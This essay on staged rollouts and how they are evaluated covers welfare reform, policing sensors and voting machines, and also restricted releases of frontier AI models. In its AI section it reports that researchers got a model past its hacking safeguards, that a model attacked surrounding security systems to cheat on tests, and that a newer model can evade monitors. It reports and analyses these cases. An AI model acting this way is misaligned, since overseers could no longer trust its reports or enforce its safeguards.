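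### What Universal Credit tested and what it missed

Universal Credit replaced six British benefits with a single monthly payment that people claim and manage online. It began in north-west England in April 2013, mainly for single unemployed people, and spread to other new claimants between 2015 and 2018. The government said it would "test and learn". The department in charge planned to use the early service to learn about its processes and the policy, according to *Universal Credit* (2014), a progress report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

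The order in which areas started Universal Credit was fairly good for research, though it was not random. Baxter, Tindall and colleagues (2026) report in *Impacts of the Universal Credit welfare reform on well-being* that officials told them they had chosen the order for administrative reasons and to spread the early areas across the country, without considering how well an area was doing or was expected to do. Earlier studies had found no link between an area's start date and features such as ethnicity or health.

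The department made little use of this. The National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) counted 113,000 late payments of new claims in 2017. The government expected the reform to put 200,000 more people into work, but the report concluded that the department would never be able to measure whether it had. The minister, Esther McVey, told Parliament that the department agreed it could not measure the exact number, but she still defended the approach, saying "we will learn as we go along" (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2018).

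"Test and learn" seems to have served mainly to find faults in the service, much like a canary release in software. It could not show whether the reform got people into work. Unemployment was falling across Britain while the reform spread, so the department would have had to compare areas to find out.

Wickham, Bentley and colleagues (2020), working outside government, made such a comparison in *Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit*. They matched 52,187 people from a national household survey, running since 2009, to the month when Universal Credit reached their area. They then compared the change in psychological distress among unemployed people, who were eligible, with the change among everybody else. The share of unemployed people in distress had been about 36%, and it rose by 6.6 percentage points more than the share in the comparison group (95% confidence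 interval 1.7 to 11.4). They estimated that the reform had pushed about 64,000 unemployed people into serious distress by the end of 2018, though the figure could be as low as 10,000. They found no evidence that it had moved people into jobs.

One weakness of their comparison is that people with jobs are not a close match for people without them. The two groups had moved in parallel before the reform, but something else could have hurt unemployed people especially around the time each area switched. The later study by Baxter and colleagues avoids this by comparing people in low-income households in areas that had Universal Credit with similar people in areas still waiting. It used 245,658 survey responses and one of the newer methods for handling staggered start dates. They estimate that claimants' life satisfaction fell by 0.66 points and their anxiety rose by 0.79, both on scales from 0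 to 10. Anxiety rose more among disabled people, single people and those under 25.

A before-and-after comparison would have missed most of this harm. In the raw data, average life satisfaction rose from 7.0 to 7.1 after Universal Credit arrived, and average happiness rose by the same amount.

The size of the effect per claimant is less certain than its direction. Baxter and colleagues measured the change across all low-income households and divided it by the share who said they received Universal Credit. They note that people may under-report benefits in surveys. If one claimant in five did not report receiving it, the true effects would be a fifth smaller than the published ones, but still substantial.

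The official evaluation could not have found any of this because, as Wickham and colleagues point out, it covered only the labour market and included no plan to look at health. Their paper came out in February 2020, more than a year after the rollout had reached every area.

By then the rollout was very hard to reverse. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, had said in 2018 that there was "really no practical choice but to keep on keeping on". He also thought the department had been more committed to pressing ahead than to listening to claimants in hardship. Evidence of harm could still have led to policy changes, such as a shorter wait for the first payment, but it could no longer protect people in the areas due to start last.

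The same thing happened when the department began moving people who were still on the old benefits. It sent them a notice with a deadline for claiming Universal Credit, and stopped their old benefit if they missed it. It started with people on tax credits because it expected their cases to be fairly straightforward. By the end of 2023 it had sent 346,550 notices, and 21% of households had not applied and had lost their benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024).

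Some of those people may have had good reasons not to claim, such as a better job, but nobody knew how many. The department said it was not concerned, and it had received only 20 complaints about the process in nine months. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned it not to conclude from this that all was well. People who did not understand the letter, or were too ill to open it, are unlikely to complain.

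Complaints had misled the government in the opposite direction in Andhra Pradesh. The officials who lost money through the Smartcards had easy access to politicians and used it, while the labourers who gained were scattered across thousands of villages. In both places, the number of complaints reflected how easily people could complain, and was a poor guide to how many people the government had helped or hurt.

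The department played down the losses when it first reported on the moves, saying that most people on tax credits had managed the change "with minimal support". That was true, but *Managed migration 2*, from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), points out that 28% had not claimed and had lost their payments, according to the accompanying figures. The department commissioned fieldwork on why people were not moving, but CPAG's *Managed migration briefing 6* (2024) said it was unlikely to finish in time to affect the next moves. The official *Evaluation of those invited to move to Universal Credit from tax credits* came out in February 2026, after tax credits had ended.

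### Harm to other services, and benefits that came too late

A new system can also hurt people who have nothing to do with it. During 2017 and 2018, Chicago installed microphones that detect gunfire and alert the police. It put them in 12 of its 22 police districts, choosing those with the most gun violence. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used the staggered installation dates to study how quickly the police responded to the most urgent emergency calls, which the sensors were not meant to change.

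After a district got the sensors, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send an officer to such a call, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The police also became less likely to make an arrest. This is probably because officers had to respond to each alert by looking for a gunman, often without finding one, and the department had not hired extra officers to do this. The delays were worse when fewer officers were on duty.

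The system hurt people who called 911 about something other than gunfire, including victims of domestic violence. They lived in the same violent districts that the sensors were meant to help. A trial that measured only how fast the police reached gunfire would have made the system look like a success. The researchers' results came about five years after the last of these districts started using the sensors. The city switched the sensors off in 2024, but the mayor had already promised in his election campaign to do so.

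The benefits agency should look for the same kind of problem. If its most experienced caseworkers are busy checking the AI system's drafts, people with appeals or emergency claims may wait longer, and the delay will not show up in the error rate on ordinary claims.

Electronic voting machines worked in Brazil, and the people who had to wait for them were worse off. On the earlier paper ballots, voters in state legislature elections had to write a candidate's name or number, and many who could not read well left the ballot blank or spoiled it. The machines let them type a number and check the candidate's photograph.

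The authorities introduced the voting machines in larger municipalities first. In 1998 municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used the machines while smaller ones used paper, and by 2000 the whole country had switched. Thomas Fujiwara's *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) compared places just above the cut-off with places just below it. A town with 41,000 voters is much like a town with 40,000, so the comparison is nearly as good as a lottery, although it applies directly only to places of about that size.

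The voting machines reduced uncounted votes by more than a tenth of the turnout, mostly among less educated voters. Muralidharan and colleagues cite this as a case of technology getting around illiteracy. Fujiwara also compared states where more voters got the machines with states where fewer did. State governments began to spend more on health care, which poor people rely on, and less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies.

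Many people in the smaller towns therefore cast votes in 1998 that nobody counted. The machines reached those towns two years later, but the legislators elected in 1998 served for four years. Nobody could have known the size of this loss beforehand, and there may not have been enough machines for everyone. But an organiser with too few machines can send them first to the places with the most spoiled ballots, which were known from earlier elections. Fujiwara's estimate came 15 years after the last places had switched, though in this case the delay did no harm because the whole country already had the machines.

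### Evidence that arrives after the last wave

Private companies also stage launches, and they have even less reason to publish the results. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then spread from college to college in an order the company chose, starting with other selective ones, before opening to the general public in September 2006. Students at the colleges still waiting were a comparison group, and a national survey already covered American students' mental health.

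In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health got slightly worse on average after Facebook reached their college, and that more students said poor mental health was affecting their studies. The damage seems to have come from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The order in which colleges got Facebook was not random, so the result depends on the assumption that mental health at different colleges would have followed parallel trends without it. The study also covers an early version of the site, which had no news feed for much of the period, so it is a weak guide to what social media does now.

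The result appeared 16 years after the last group of colleges stopped being useful as a comparison. If somebody had published it in 2007, parents, colleges and regulators would have had it before most people joined.

| Rollout | Who or what decided the order | When it reached everyone, or stopped | When the studies appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh | Lottery | Last group started over two years after the first | 2016, but the state had results by 2013 |
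| Automated welfare in Indiana | State officials, avoiding the biggest counties | Stopped in January 2009 | 2023 |
| Universal Credit for new claims | Administrative reasons | End of 2018 | 2020 and 2026 |
| Electronic voting in Brazil | Number of voters | 2000 | 2015 |
| Facebook at American colleges | The company | Opened to the public in 2006 | 2022 |

Publication dates make the problem look a little worse than it is, because journals are slow and researchers often share results before publication. In Andhra Pradesh, the government had the findings three years before the paper came out, but that was because it had signed an agreement with the researchers before the rollout began. In the other four cases, the researchers studied a rollout that somebody else had designed for another purpose.

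Indiana's welfare agency had enough data to spot problems early in its rollout. It had monthly enrolment figures for every county going back to 2002, and Wu and Meyer got nearly the same results from those counts as from the agency's confidential records. By April 2008, the first 12 counties had lost a tenth of their food-benefit recipients while enrolment in the waiting counties was rising. An analyst with a spreadsheet could have shown this to the governor before the third wave in May, which included the state's second and third largest cities. Instead, The Nation reports, Indiana ignored the early trouble and added 47 counties. The governor later called the plan a "flawed concept".

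The state halted the expansion because the service had collapsed, which was clear without comparing counties. The halt protected the counties still waiting, including Indianapolis. The 59 counties that already had the system kept it for most of another year, until the state ended the contract in December 2009. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in those counties was still about 2% lower than elsewhere.

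The harm from Universal Credit would have been harder to detect in time. Wickham and colleagues' estimate, which uses data from the whole rollout, has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Halfway through, with half as much information, the standard error would have been about 3.5 points. If the true effect was the 6.6 points they found, the halfway result would have been statistically significant at the usual level slightly less than half the time. The looser test suggested for the agency's gates, which allows a one in five chance of a false alarm, would have detected the effect about 85% of the time.

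A government that judges a rollout too soon may abandon something good. Andhra Pradesh would have lost a valuable programme if it had acted on the first bad stories, and Indiana's officials could have argued in April 2008 that call centre staff were still learning. Comparison with waiting areas is useful in both situations, since it refuted the bad stories in Andhra Pradesh and would have confirmed the complaints in Indiana.

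### AI in schools, and official advice

Governments are starting to introduce AI in the same way. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, gives pupils and teachers access to AI tools and trains teachers to use them. The plan was to start with 3,000 teachers and about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh years of school, then add vocational schools and a new intake of tenth-year pupils in 2026.

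The programme's stages are poorly suited to measuring its effect on learning. It started with the same school years across the whole country, so no large group of similar pupils was still waiting. Researchers can compare the first pupils with those who left school a year or two earlier, but the earlier pupils were free to use chatbots too, and the chatbots have changed since. They can also compare them with vocational pupils, who follow different courses and often have different plans. Surveys and usage records can show whether pupils ask for explanations or just copy answers, but not whether they learn more mathematics than they would have without the programme.

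Estonia could have gathered better evidence by drawing lots among schools, giving half of them the tools and training in September and the rest the following January, and testing all the pupils in December. No pupil would have waited more than a few months. Pupils in the waiting schools would have gone on using free chatbots at home, so the trial would have measured what the programme adds to that, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it. Estonia could still hold such a lottery among schools or year groups that have yet to join.

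The British Treasury's handbook on evaluation, the *Magenta Book*, advises departments to plan a policy's evaluation while they are still designing the policy. It treats a phased start as one way to get a comparison group. A supplement, *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, applies the same thinking to AI and favours randomised trials where feasible.

The advice is sound, but it has not been enough on its own. The Treasury issued an edition of the *Magenta Book* in 2011, two years before Universal Credit began. The department that ran the reform staged it over more than five years, in an order well suited to comparison, but left academics to study its effects on people's health.

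Unlike the others, the Andhra Pradesh trial had someone assigned to make the comparison, access to the places still waiting, and an official who would read the result. The benefits agency could arrange this before period 1. It could appoint an analyst from outside the project team and give that person monthly records from all 12 offices, including claims that people abandon or fail to renew. It could also pay a welfare charity to phone a random sample of people who have dropped out, because they are the least likely to get in touch. With 20 calls per office every two months, the charity would have spoken to 60 people from wave 1 before wave 2 began.

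## What restricted releases of frontier AI models can and cannot show

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, often release a new one to a few organisations first, mainly because they fear misuse. These organisations look for faults, and everyone else gets time to prepare. In the cases below, no company chose its early users by lot or reported how similar organisations fared without the model.

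### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but released only the smallest of four versions because it was concerned about misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the company wanted time between releases to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

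Each stage of GPT-2's release brought a larger model to everyone at once, so there was no waiting group. Much of what OpenAI learned came from four research organisations that studied the full model before its release. In its final announcement, OpenAI reported a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. The small increase between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. Both results were useful, but the researchers could have produced them even if OpenAI had published nothing until November.

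The public stages of GPT-2's release could add evidence of real misuse. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not know of every threat. This is weak reassurance, because anyone could run the published versions on their own computer, where OpenAI could not monitor their use. OpenAI's software for detecting GPT-2's text caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

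The delay also gave less time than it seemed to, because other people were replicating GPT-2. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that they had made a copy and planned to publish it.

A company can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but 12 days later somebody leaked the weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites this leak as a warning about staged releases. The companies in the 2026 cases kept the weights to themselves, so they could monitor how people used the models and switch the models off.

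### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would not release the model generally. Instead, the company would give access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their own systems.

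On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use.

| Open-source software, by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
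| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that only an AI model had rated as serious.)

Anthropic applied the 62% confirmation rate to the whole list and projected nearly 3,900 real, serious flaws. That projection is too high if the checkers began with the most convincing reports. The last two rows, which are more informative, show that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw and that some asked Anthropic to slow down. The limited release therefore showed that people could not fix software as fast as the model could find flaws in it, which was worth learning before many more people had such a model.

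The restricted release of Mythos Preview did not show that anyone was safer. Anthropic's evidence of improvement consists mostly of comparisons with the past. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. It may also have already fixed the easiest flaws using the older model, which would make the newer one look worse than it is. Mozilla could have resolved this by running both models on the same version of Firefox with the same budget, which would not have required a staged release.

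In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expects readers to trust figures it will not explain. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. That is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic reasonably withholds details so that attackers cannot use unpatched flaws, but it could let an independent auditor check the data in confidence.

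### Switching two models off and on again

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either form. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

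The US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the problem was too narrow to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in steps. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

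During the dispute, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to older and cheaper models, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. This comparison was useful because the risk of misuse depends on what a model adds to the other tools available to an attacker. On this evidence, Fable 5 added little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anybody with access to the models and the report could repeat the test.

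Researchers can sometimes learn a lot when a company withdraws a tool, because they can see how the same people manage without it. The suspension of Fable 5 was a poor experiment of this kind because the public had used the model for only three days, everyone lost it at the same moment, and the version that returned had different safeguards.

Some Glasswing members kept the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed this, according to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Researchers could compare these members with those that lost access, but because the order applied to foreigners, they would largely be comparing American organisations with foreign ones. The foreign organisations may have had different software, different attackers and fewer staff.

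### The government joins the queue

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under a voluntary framework, a developer can let the government test such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, then choose those partners together with the government. The order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence. In August, the White House planned to keep the framework secret, and it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

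Thirty days is enough time for government testers to measure what a model can do and to attack its safeguards. They learn much less about how people will use the model, because they are not ordinary users.

OpenAI was the first to go through an improvised version of this process. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that OpenAI had shared their names with the government. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

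The preview was meant partly to test whether the safeguards let legitimate users do their work. A preview is well suited to this because a company that cannot finish a task will complain. But with only 20 companies, a problem that none of them has could still affect up to about one company in seven, and even that limit assumes that later customers resemble the first 20.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September. The model went first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and OpenAI promised it to paying users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to include a wider group of defenders later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this was the first model the company had rated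 as critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI conceded that the safeguards would sometimes obstruct legitimate defensive work.

The best evidence about Astra's safety came from tests rather than from its staged release. In one test, OpenAI set very hard tasks and left models a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation based on 54,000 tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Because such tests give both models the same kind of work, background trends and differences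 between users can't explain the results.

OpenAI found that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than its predecessor and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. Some of the fall in flags may therefore reflect behaviour that the monitors missed, though OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra keeps to its instructions better. The same doubt applies to a staged launch, because the company relies on its monitors to judge whether the first wave went well.

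### Why the first users are a poor guide

A company chooses early users it trusts, so it should expect a preview without misuse even if the safeguards are bad. Suppose one member of the public in 10,000 would try to use a new model to attack somebody. A launch to a million people would include about 100 attackers, while a preview with 20 vetted companies would probably include none.

Companies partly make up for this by paying people to attack the safeguards. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the government received a report of a way around them within three days of the launch. That bypass seems to have been minor, but it shows that selected testers can miss weaknesses even after a long search.

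Trusted users may also be better able to benefit than others. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and has the engineers to fix them. A small water company might find as many bugs but have only one person to fix them.

Early users may also hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early. Testers would then have less fear of losing access if they published unflattering results, and the board could pick a wider range of users than the developer might. Anthropic's partners were neither anonymous nor independent in this sense, so their praise deserves some caution.

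A developer also cannot see what people do with models it does not run. If criminals break into a hospital's network using a rival's model, or a model they run themselves, the attack will not appear in Anthropic's usage records. A fall in misuse on the company's own servers could mean that attackers have given up or that they have switched to other models.

Comparing early users with outsiders would be difficult even if someone collected the data. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including outsiders, so the comparison understates what the model achieved. This benefit to outsiders, called spillover, is the main purpose of the release. Anthropic says that Glasswing also prompted many other organisations to check their own code with publicly available models, which would narrow the gap further. Spillover can also do harm, because attackers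 can study a patch to learn what it fixed, then look for people who have not installed it.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricted releases provide a list of flaws, reports from users and some time to act on both, though the amount of time varied a great deal.

| Model | Who had it first | Time before a wider release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Everyone, but only in smaller versions | 9 months |
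| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | At least 9 weeks, until Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | Planned as a few weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak Access | Planned as a few days |

A few days is too short to patch much, because maintainers needed two weeks to fix a typical serious flaw and users then had to install the patch. For Astra, the longer restriction on its hacking abilities mattered more than the short wait for the general version.

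Competitors also limit the head start. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By 26 June OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. If a developer holds a model back for a year to gather better evidence, the public may have something similar for most of that time.

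### Whether those left out have a fair complaint

Several American banks had access to Mythos Preview in April while European ones were still waiting. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all institutions should be able to use it, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse. Retail Banker International reported that India's national payments body was also trying to get early access with a few banks. Anthropic planned to include British financial institutions within about a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

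In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also been invited to join, but after the export order it learned that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine.

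The security case for a small group is strong. A model that helps a bank find security flaws can also help a thief find them, and in May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards good enough for a public release. Each additional user is another way for access to leak. If each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one will is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. Heise mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos soon after its introduction.

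But people without the model remain exposed to attackers who may soon have something like it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The benefits agency with 12 offices would be left out. It would gain from repairs to its operating system, but no Glasswing partner would look for flaws in the software it wrote to store claimants' addresses.

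Giving priority to widely used software is a good answer to part of the complaint, because one repair can protect millions of outsiders, but it does nothing for software that only one organisation uses. Nationality is also a crude measure of risk. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps protect a whole continent, so the case for excluding it is much weaker than for excluding an unknown company.

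The lack of clear rules makes the complaint more serious. Critics quoted in Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, see an informal licensing system with no published criteria and no right of appeal. A government can have good reasons to keep its tests of hacking ability secret. It has less reason to hide the general standards an applicant must meet, and a refused applicant could appeal confidentially.

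Developers can also help people without giving them the restricted model. Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that uses its public models to find and repair software flaws. In its first three weeks, customers patched over 2,100 flaws, compared with 75 serious ones patched in open-source projects. The gap is mainly because companies can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. A developer could also scan an outsider's software with the restricted model and send back only the results, which would suit a hospital or benefits agency that needs the repairs more than it needs the model. The executive order moves in this direction by directing American agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

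### A lottery for part of the access

No AI developer seems to have chosen its early users at random, but developers could assign some early access by lottery. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three levels of access to its models' hacking abilities, and security teams can apply for them. An application process like this produces the group of qualified applicants that a lottery needs.

Suppose 400 organisations qualify and the developer can support only 200 at first. It could reserve places for the few whose failure would be catastrophic, fill the remaining places by lottery, and admit everyone else three months later. The developer can't serve everyone at once, so the lottery only changes who waits.

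Comparing how many flaws each group reports would be misleading, because organisations with the model will find more of them, while the same flaws stay hidden in the waiting group. A fairer measure is how many organisations outside testers can break into, provided the testers do not know which ones have the model. If each group had 200 organisations and testers broke into half of those waiting, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 36% among those with the model.

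Real attacks would be much harder to study. If 2% of the waiting organisations suffer a serious break-in over three months and the model halves that risk, the developer should expect four break-ins in the waiting group and two in the group with access. Luck could easily produce that difference. The developer would need about 2,300 organisations in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the effect. Attackers might also switch from the protected organisations to the waiting ones, which would make the model look more effective than it was.

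Anthropic could avoid much of the security problem by randomising which software it scans, because no outsider would need access to the model. It can't examine every open-source project at once, so it could draw lots among projects of similar importance and compare how many serious flaws other people discover in the scanned and unscanned projects over the next year. It should never randomise the timing of its reports, though, because delaying a report of a known flaw would leave users exposed for the sake of the data.

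Random assignment could also help judge safeguards. During a preview, OpenAI could, with a partner's agreement, randomly send each of the partner's tasks to the old model or the new one and count how often each model blocks legitimate work or exceeds its instructions. This would be more realistic than a simulation. Twenty companies could supply thousands of tasks, but the results would describe only those companies.

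None of these lotteries could measure the harm that most worries governments, which is misuse of the model by attackers. Attackers can strike both groups, so comparing the groups leaves out any danger that the model creates for everyone. A trial among banks also cannot show what criminals would do with the same model. Developers cannot run a randomized trial on criminals, so they have to rely on hired attackers, reports of real incidents and tests of what other available models can already do.

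A lottery would not help organisations that the law excludes, either. It would also lose much of its value if officials could remove winners afterwards, since the early group would again consist of organisations the government preferred. A government that helps choose the partners should therefore raise its objections before the draw.
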